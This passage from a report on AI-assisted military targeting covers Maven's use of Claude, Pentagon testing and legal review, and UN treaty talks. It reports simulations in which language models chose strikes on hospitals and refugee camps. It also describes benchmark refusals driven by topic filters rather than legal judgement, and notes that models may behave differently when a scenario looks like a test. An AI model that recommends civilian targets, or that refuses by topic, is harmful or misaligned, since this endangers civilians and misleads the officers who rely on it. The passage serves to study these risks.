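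Developers could train models on many labelled examples of aid convoys, but it is more reliable to compare a suspected convoy with the routes that aid groups have reported. Devitt and colleagues propose a shared network for such reports, with records that nobody can secretly alter. The reports have to reach whoever is choosing the target. At Kunduz, the hospital was on the no-strike list, but that information did not reach the people choosing the target. Reports would also not protect aid workers from a force that attacks them on purpose, and could help it find them.

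### Cuts to US civilian-protection staff

These tools rely on people to keep the lists current, investigate warnings and find out whom a strike harmed. The United States began hiring such people in 2022, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm. The Trump administration ended that programme in 2025.

That year the administration also tried to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was set up to develop training and doctrine. An unnamed defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress had required the centre by law and would have to repeal that requirement before the centre could close. By 2026, however, Just Security described the Pentagon's ability to reduce civilian harm as "gutted". Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, had one person left on its civilian-harm team, and Zhang reported that the Pentagon was using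 AI instead.

The software cannot easily replace the people who update no-strike lists and investigate incidents. Palantir's check always searches the No Strike List, but Wes Bryant says the cuts stopped his former office from updating such lists. Palantir's engineers suggest adding newer sources, such as phone locations and reports from aid workers, but someone has to judge whether those are reliable. CNA was able to discover that half of the incidents in Afghanistan were misidentifications because people had recorded and investigated them. If nobody does that work, developers will not learn which civilians their software missed, and those are the examples they most need for training.

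## Language models that recommend targets

A large language model can summarise forty intelligence reports about a building, rank possible targets or draft the recommendation a commander reads. Its mistakes are harder to count than those of an image classifier, which gives each picture a label from a fixed list and a score. Suppose one report describes soldiers in a house and a later one mentions children there. A summary that omits the second report contains no false statement, but it could still lead an officer to approve a strike.

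### Instructions as objectives

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. They usually use the same log loss as for classifiers, with the word that came next as the correct answer. They then train the model further to give answers that people or other models rate highly, for example as helpful or safe. Most of this training is unrelated to choosing targets.

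A language model receives its military task after training, as an instruction. An officer might type, "rank these sites by their value to the enemy's air defences". The instruction defines a good answer, much as a training objective does for a classifier, but it doesn't change the numbers inside the model. Anyone with access can rewrite it in seconds without retraining or testing anything. If the instruction leaves out civilians, only the model's general training or a standing instruction can lead the model to consider them.

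An instruction that asks for a fixed number of targets can also set the threshold for evidence without anyone noticing. Suppose an officer asks for the 50 best targets in a district where the records strongly support only 30. A model that follows this instruction will add 20 weaker candidates and may describe all 50 with the same confidence. Asking for every site with two independent recent reports of military use would be safer, because the model can then return fewer sites when the evidence is limited. If the model writes "90% confidence" beside each entry, that figure should not be treated as a probability until someone has checked its calibration.

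### Language models in Maven

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to classified networks. According to CSIS, Claude then powered Maven's language functions, which include tools for analysing uploaded documents and building interactive assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections. An unnamed NGA official told her that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain in speed from computer vision, though these figures don't measure accuracy.

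Reports disagree about what Claude did in the 2026 Iran campaign. Two people cited by The Washington Post said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Arms Control Association reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them, and produce new lists after reading damage reports. Responsible Statecraft reports that Bloomberg's sources called Claude central to Maven.

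Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on to Maven, which could combine data and assess damage before it had any language model. The article, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, argues that Claude "does not directly provide targeting recommendations" but helps Maven's other parts work together and makes them easier to operate.

These accounts may describe the same arrangement. An officer could ask Claude for the most important missile sites, and Claude could pass the request to an older ranking program and write up the result. Maven would then have suggested the targets without Claude choosing them, though Claude would still have affected which details the officer read. The Post's wording does not separate Claude's work from the rest of Maven's, and in early March the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using the model,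 according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). On the Minab school strike, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot like Claude had apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

Anthropic cannot determine what Claude contributed either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists it as undisputed that the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its models. Maven's logs could show Claude's contribution if they record each request and answer.

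Other military projects give language models a larger part in planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* describes Thunderforge, a US project begun in 2025 to draft operations plans and orders and test them in automated war games. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) also lists Defense Llama, built by Scale AI, and China's ChatBIT, which had both reached the demonstration stage.

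Some of these projects use agents, which are language models that carry out a series of steps with other software. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that the features that make agents useful for combining data and managing battles, such as a memory that changes as they work, also leave human judgement with little effect. For example, an officer who approves the last of twenty steps may never see the choices the agent made in the first nineteen. The paper rejects a ban on agents for these tasks as unrealistic.

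### The "Red Lines and Grey Zones" simulations

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, published in October 2025, tests which targets language models choose when they run a war themselves. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, all since superseded, in 90 simulations of an air war. Each model ran ten simulations set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

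In one simulation, copies of the same model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose up to three of 30 actions, from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" sites such as a bridge or power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians. After each turn, a language model summarised the events for use in the next turn.

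Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. Choosing a civilian target conflicts with the rule of distinction, so he called it a red line. A dual-use strike may be lawful, but the attacker has to consider proportionality and precautions, so he called it a grey zone. To measure moral harm, he gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real attacks on similar places. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a residential city as 221. He gave strikes on military targets no death count.

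| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 5–9 | 22.9 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

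All three models chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 chose significantly more than Gemini 2.5, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. It was also significantly more likely than either of the other models to choose at least one civilian target. The models did not differ significantly in their number of dual-use strikes. Drinkall also recorded the deadliest civilian or dual-use strike in each simulation, and Llama 3.1's were significantly deadlier than GPT-4o's.

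Across all models, expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns of the simulations to 27.7 in the last five. A test limited to one decision would not detect such a rise.

The study found little regional bias. The region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes, but two models chose more dual-use targets in some regions. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini 2.5 chose 1.82 times as many in the Middle East and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe, while Llama 3.1 chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe. With only ten simulations per model and region, the study could easily have missed smaller biases.

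Drinkall lists several other limits. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The scenario had no random events or uncertain intelligence, and the death estimates are rough because real tolls depend on things like the time of day. He also had no human players for comparison, so the results do not show whether officers given the same actions to choose from would have done better.

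The design may also have exaggerated the differences between models. Because the same model controlled all six countries, Llama 3.1 was responding to attacks by other copies of Llama 3.1, and a small tendency to escalate could have grown with each turn. The average number of expected deaths per strike can also mislead. A model that strikes one refugee camp averages 86. If it also strikes nine bridges, its average falls to about 13, although total expected deaths rise from 86 to 131.

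Still, the civilian strikes are hard to excuse, because the menu named each target, so a model that chose "refugee camp" had not mistaken it for a barracks. The simulations therefore tested which targets a model would choose when given correct information, not whether it could tell a civilian site from a military one.

### Tests of newer models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Each model wrote a plan of action rather than choosing from a list of options. Three language models then graded the plans using checklists that military lawyers had drawn up from the law of war. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's plans respected.

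| Model | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.2, a small model that runs on a laptop | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, and attacks on protected sites made up 27%. The large commercial models mostly made subtler errors, such as misjudging proportionality, while small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Small models matter because a military may want a model that works without a network connection. Compressing Llama 3.2 further, by storing its numbers less precisely, cut its compliance to 7.5%.

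How often a model refused to answer was a poor guide to its legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude but scored lower. All three commercial models refused scenarios connected with the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues conclude that refusals reflect filters for sensitive topics more than an understanding of the law.

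They also replaced some of the facts in each scenario with conflicting reports. Doing this to 40% of the facts lowered Claude's score for the tactical quality of its plans from 0.84 to 0.48, while removing 40% of the information lowered it only to 0.74. Models tended to follow one report without pointing out the contradiction. In real targeting, a database may list a building as a barracks when an analyst has noted that it is a school. A model that follows the database and doesn't mention the note could hide the fact that should stop an attack. The quality score covers target choice, allocation of forces, timing and the safety of one's own troops, but gives no points for sparing civilians.

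Letting models reason at length before answering raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that telling models to list three legal constraints first could bring a similar benefit with little extra computation. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it and compared only the models' built-in reasoning modes.

Small differences in the compliance scores mean little. The three graders were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were also among the models tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, each agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish Claude or GPT-5.4 Pro from a model that scored 31%, but not from each other. The test also deliberately used hard cases such as human shields, so 92% compliance does not mean that 8% of real recommendations would be unlawful.

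*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%. One question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer restates the rule that the harm must not be excessive, so a model can get it right without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive. GPT-4o chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations, which suggests that a model can answer questions about a rule correctly without consistently applying it.

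### What a text simulation can show

These tests can show that a model can make a bad recommendation, and they can compare models given the same task. They are much less reliable for predicting what a model will recommend in use, because its behaviour can depend on how the tester words the task. Asking for "the fastest way to stop the missile fire" might produce different targets from asking for a plan that a military lawyer would approve. Drinkall varied the region but says his results need more testing with different prompts. A military could rerun the scenarios with the exact instructions its staff use, and again whenever those instructions change.

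A model may also behave differently if the text looks like a test. Drinkall's scenarios did not use real country names, and Li and colleagues replaced theirs with labels such as "Nation A". This reduces the chance that a model recalls what happened in a real war, but makes the scenario look artificial. A model might then act more ruthlessly because it responds as if the war were a game, or more carefully because its training rewarded caution in tests. Readers cannot tell from the published scores which effect is larger.

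No text simulation measures accuracy about real buildings, because the tester writes the facts and a "military command bunker" in the scenario is always a bunker. A perfect score would therefore not protect against an out-of-date record like the one for the school in Minab. Measuring that risk would require files on real sites, including outdated files, and investigators who had independently established what each building was.

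### Who sets a model's limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has revealed some details of how limits on military models work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used separate models called Claude Gov. Their monitoring can only record risk scores, not block answers, and Anthropic cannot access the scores.

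Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Neither prohibition covers a target list that a person reviews and approves, so the reported use in Iran could comply with both. The most important limits on decision support come from training, which Anthropic controls, and from the instructions and review procedures, which the military and its contractors control.

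In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the company had based its proposals on knowledge of how its models fail. This is reasonable, because a developer may know of weaknesses that a customer has not discovered.

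The government holds that the military must decide how to use its own tools. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, Anthropic has no access that would let it switch the model off during an operation, which is the case where this worry would be strongest. A written restriction agreed in advance is also easier to plan around than a refusal in the middle of a battle. The phrase "all lawful uses" gives little guidance on how reliable a model must be, because the law sets no maximum error rate.

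After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which barred the military's contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. In August 2026 the California court ruled for Anthropic on one designation. In September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that a rehearing was likely but not yet granted. These cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and will not establish whether Claude is reliable enough to recommend targets.

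In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court noted that the Pentagon had begun removing Claude from its systems. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks, although CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, Maven would use. A replacement will have been trained differently, so it could produce a different list of targets from the same instructions and intelligence files.

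## Testing and legal review before use

Before a military uses an AI targeting system, testers need to find out how often it makes mistakes, about whom and under what conditions, and whether its users catch the mistakes. When the Pentagon replaces Claude with another company's language model, what it learned from testing Claude no longer applies. The same is true when it replaces an image classifier or a weapon.

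### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a system gets through a test without mistaking a single civilian vehicle for a target. Its true error rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

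p ≈ 3/n

That is where the earlier figures for a hard limit on false positives come from: about 300 clean trials for 1%, and about 3,000 for 1 in 1,000. If the system makes any errors, testers need more:

| Errors during the test | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

Good systems often fail the shortest test, which allows no errors in 3,000 trials. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37% chance of passing. It would have about an 86% chance of passing a test of 10,500 trials that allowed up to five errors. The longer test costs more, but it makes testers less likely to reject a good system or explain away a single error.

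A pass is also weaker evidence if the developer has submitted several versions. A system with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of making no errors in 3,000 trials. If a developer submits 14 such versions, there is about an even chance that at least one passes by luck. Testers should therefore report the versions that failed as well as the one that passed.

### Images from the same flight

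The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent. But consecutive frames of drone video usually show the same vehicles in the same light, so a system that gets one frame right will probably get the next one right.

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r. It is 0 if the results within a flight are unrelated and 1 if every frame in a flight repeats the same result. For N frames in total, with m frames from each flight:

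equivalent independent trials = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

A test might use 3,000 frames from 30 flights, 100 per flight, with a correlation of 0.5 between results from the same flight. Dividing 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 shows that the frames carry about as much information as 59 independent trials. If the system makes no errors in the test, the upper bound on its error rate is about 5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give.

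| Frames | Flights | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 59 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 60 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 545 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Testing on ten times as many frames from the same 30 flights barely lowers the bound, while spreading the original 3,000 frames over 300 flights cuts it to about a ninth. A supplier's claim to have tested on "millions of frames" therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the number of flights, places and days.

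The calculation is approximate and requires a value for r. Testers cannot estimate r from a test with no errors, because every result is the same. They could estimate it from an earlier version of the system that made mistakes, or, more cautiously, count each flight as one trial.

### Rare groups and untested places

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are ambulances. A system that identifies every ambulance might score 99.5% overall. If it got all 20 wrong and nothing else changed, it would score 99.3%. Few buyers would notice the 0.2-point difference, and none could tell from the overall score that ambulances caused it.

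Testers can report a separate result for each group, but they also need enough examples of each. If the system correctly identifies all 20 ambulances in a test, its true error rate for ambulances could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 ambulances, photographed on separate occasions and all identified correctly.

Testing in different conditions requires many more images. Five kinds of civilian vehicle in four types of terrain, by day and by night, make 40 groups, which need 12,000 images at 300 per group. If the system's true error rate were exactly 1% in every group, about two of the 40 would pass with no errors by luck. Reducing the chance of any such pass to 5% requires about 670 images per group, or 27,000 in all. Few militaries will have that many for every group, so they need to decide which mistakes would be worst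 and test for those first. For groups with too few images, they should report the result as "no errors in 20, so up to 14%" and restrict the system's use.

Testing in the wrong place can hide a weakness that the training data did not cause. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers train it on images from many climates but validate it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust it to do better in the European trials, they fit it more closely to Europe, and it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing. A fairer test uses a region whose results the developers have never seen. The difference can be large, as it was for the radar network described earlier, whose accuracy collapsed in new scenes.

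Testers also need people who try to defeat the system. Crootof recounts a DARPA test in which eight Marines had to get past software trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the software detected none of them. A test that used only Marines walking normally would have missed these failures. The sample-size formulas do not help either, because an enemy who finds one trick that works will use it every time.

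### Testing people and software together

When a person reviews a classifier's output, the rate of wrong strikes depends on both the classifier's error rate and how often the person approves a wrong recommendation. People tend to trust a machine that is usually right.

Tests of the software alone can favour a tool whose users approve more wrong targets, and so can benchmarks in which a language model answers questions by itself. In an invented example, one tool is right 90% of the time and its users catch 60% of its mistakes, so they approve 4 wrong targets for every 100 recommendations. A second tool is right 95% of the time, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 10% of its mistakes, so they approve 4.5 wrong targets for every 100.

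Past accidents show that crews can accept a machine's errors but also overlook its correct readings. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof calls automation bias a primary cause, because the ship's combat system had labelled the plane with a fighter's icon and the crew accepted this despite contrary evidence. But the Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending as if to attack.

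During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The crews did roughly what they had been taught, so more alert operators might not have prevented the shootdowns without different training.

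Experiments can separate these causes better than accidents can. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Half had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The computer was usually right, and the students knew that the gauges never erred. When the computer failed to prompt them, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

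The first result matters for software that detects civilians, because people can stop looking for them when the software gives no alert. The second matters for software that proposes targets. But the participants were students with little at stake, and trained officers might do better.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) describes a later experiment in which 18 people decided which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. In some rounds the software only organised the information, and in others it recommended what to do. It was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Correct advice made people faster. In the 80% condition, the software's errors reduced people's accuracy more when it made recommendations than when it only organised information. In the 60% condition, errors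 in either kind of help reduced accuracy.

The sample was only 18 people, but the result supports designing screens that put the reports, their dates and any contradictions in order so that analysts can check them. A screen that shows "target, 94%" mostly gives analysts an answer to accept.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a much larger experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers respond similarly, a short course on a new system could leave them more trusting than no course at all. But the participants were members of the public, and the trainee officers who saw wrong labels in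 the Australian shooting experiment were not noticeably misled.

Testers have to measure the rate of automation bias for each system, with the staff, screens and deadlines it will have in service. These findings do not give a general rate that a military could apply to its own system, because the rate depends on how hard the task is, how good the software is and how much time people have. The screens themselves also deserve attention. Crootof notes that a confusing navigation display led to a collision in 2017 that killed ten US sailors.

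Testers can estimate how often analysts approve wrong recommendations by planting known errors and counting the approvals. If analysts approve none of 60, the upper bound on that rate is about 5%. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people who find a mistake in every tenth file stay more alert than people who find one in 200. At one in 200, a test with 60 planted errors needs 12,000 files, or 400 hours at two minutes each. The 60 decisions should also come from many analysts, since one analyst's decisions are correlated, like frames from one flight.

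A force could keep planting fake files after the test. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. In targeting, the force would need a reliable way to stop a planted file before it led to an attack.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy instead.

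Legal reviewers of a rifle or a bomb mostly ask whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether a force can direct it at a specific military target. The second question is harder to answer for an autonomous weapon because the answer depends on its error rates. A weapon that can tell tanks from tractors in an empty desert may not be able to in farmland. Lawyers need test results broken down by place and type of object before they can decide.

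The words "some or all circumstances" allow a limited approval. Reviewers could, for example, clear a weapon for use against ships in open water but forbid its use near a harbour. Reviewers need good tests to set such limits. If nobody has tested the weapon near fishing boats, the reviewers have no basis for saying how far away the boats need to be.

Article 36 sets no maximum error rate, no minimum number of trials and no common procedure, so two states could review the same weapon, reach opposite conclusions and both comply. The article also doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and few states are publicly known to conduct them regularly.

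### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

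The directive does not ban weapons that act without a human, though it is often thought to. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early scientific and technical research, Breaking Defense reported.

The central standard of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, this does not mean constant control, and the United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. This flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defence and armed drones, but it also means that nobody can fail a weapon for falling short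 of a fixed level of judgement. The directive sets no error rate or sample size, so the rigour of a test depends on the people who plan it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) adds that those who authorise or operate a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not normally need the senior review. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a formation of tanks, instead of a single target. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks. If they may, a test against tanks in formation would reveal little about how the drones would respond to the tractors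 and lorries they would encounter during the search.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, and the deadline fell on 3 September. The memorandum also requires tests of AI systems for security and reliability, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. How much these tests protect civilians will depend partly on how the Pentagon defines reliability, because a system can work every time and still select the wrong buildings.

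### The gap for decision-support systems

The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that ranks targets for an officer to approve does not need the senior review, even if the officer approves nearly everything. Using such software can also help a weapon avoid that review. If an officer takes 20 seconds to accept a building the software recommends and a missile then flies to its coordinates, the officer has selected the target, so the missile counts as semi-autonomous.

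It is less clear whether Article 36 covers such software. The article applies to weapons and to means and methods of warfare. A program that lists targets destroys nothing itself, which suggests that it is not a weapon, but using it to choose thousands of targets could well be a new method of warfare. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argues in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* (2022) that states should review these systems.

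CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would apply stricter oversight to any system that both depends on machine learning with risks such as misidentification and contributes, with some autonomy, to decisions or advice on lethal force. The stricter oversight would apply even if a person gives the final approval.

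A broad definition would also cover the machine learning that armies use to translate messages, forecast weather and stitch maps together, since any of these can affect a strike. A full review of every such tool would take years and might leave reviewers with less time for the dangerous ones. But these tools still need some testing, because a mistranslation can contribute to an attack, as in the Airwars story. One workable rule would be to require a full legal review for software that names, scores or ranks targets or estimates civilian harm, and ordinary accuracy tests for the tools that supply it with information.

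The gap matters more if human approval is a weak safeguard, as the experiments suggest it can be. According to Oliverio, witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. The legal duty to verify targets still applies to every attack, but it falls on a commander in the middle of an operation, who cannot run 3,000 trials and may not know how the software performs on clinics.

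### When a change calls for a new review

Retraining that improves a model on average can make it worse for a particular group. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 vehicles, including 100 school buses. The old version misclassifies 500 vehicles, including one school bus that it marks as a target. The new version misclassifies only 400, but these include eight school buses marked as targets. Overall accuracy rises from 95% to 96%, but the share of school buses marked as targets rises from 1% to 8%.

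According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon policy requires a weapon to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, to show that it is still safe and works as intended. The policy can also require a new review by senior officials if there are substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets. People may disagree about which changes are "substantial", since nobody can tell from the size of a software update how much it will change the results.

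Some of the most important changes to a targeting system involve no retraining. Lowering a threshold, using a new database, rewording an instruction to a language model or moving the system to another country can each make earlier test results misleading.

A full test after every change would be impractical. Developers made dozens of changes to Maven in the months after the Minab strike, some of them meant to protect civilians. Waiting for 27,000 new images before releasing a fix for a known fault could do more harm than releasing it without them. Developers could instead run every update on a fixed set of cases that includes the worst past errors and enough examples of each protected group, and block any update that does worse on those groups. New places, new kinds of target and lower thresholds would require fresh trials and another legal review.

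However, like a validation set, the fixed set becomes less reliable the more developers use it, and a result with no failures then no longer supports the 3/n bound. An independent office would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

### Testing capacity in the United States

That job would naturally fall to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees tests of major US weapons and reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half of its previous staff. He described some of its functions as redundant and expected the change to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still run most of the tests themselves, but the cut left fewer people to check independently whether the services had tested the right things. AI systems were adding to the office's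 work at the time, and the proposed emblem test would add more.

The Pentagon also has guidelines for responsible AI that apply beyond weapons. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the office that AI projects did not always follow the guidelines closely. The projects the office surveyed included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage. Failing to follow the guidelines closely does not necessarily mean that a project skipped a test. But decision-support systems need no senior review, so guidelines like these are among the few safeguards that apply to them before use.

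Commercial pressure is unlikely to make up for weak testing. Crootof points out that military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of a defect. Contractors still have a reason to make dependable products because they want future orders. But they have less reason to prevent errors the customer never measures, and a wrongly identified civilian is easier to overlook than a missile that fails to launch.

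Congress could write some of these requirements into law. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July 2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but its approval does not make them law.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The ICRC (2026) published a working paper in August on what a binding treaty on autonomous weapons should contain. By the middle of the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, 98 states supported such a treaty or were open to negotiating one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

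The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker over the final two days. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but it still contained the word "negotiate" and references to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

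A group of government experts will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Most other governments replied that the law of war was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

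As Russia argues, the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whatever the technology, but they do not specify how to test a classifier. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI. Without altering the existing rules, a treaty could require states to test systems in the conditions where they intend to use them, report results for civilians separately and repeat the tests after major changes.

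Even a strong treaty might not cover the systems that have caused most concern so far. Nadibaidze and colleagues observe that the UN debate has focused on weapons at the end of the targeting process and overshadowed the software that supports earlier decisions. By most accounts, a person approved the targets that Maven and Lavender proposed, so a ban on weapons that select targets without human action would not have applied to either system.

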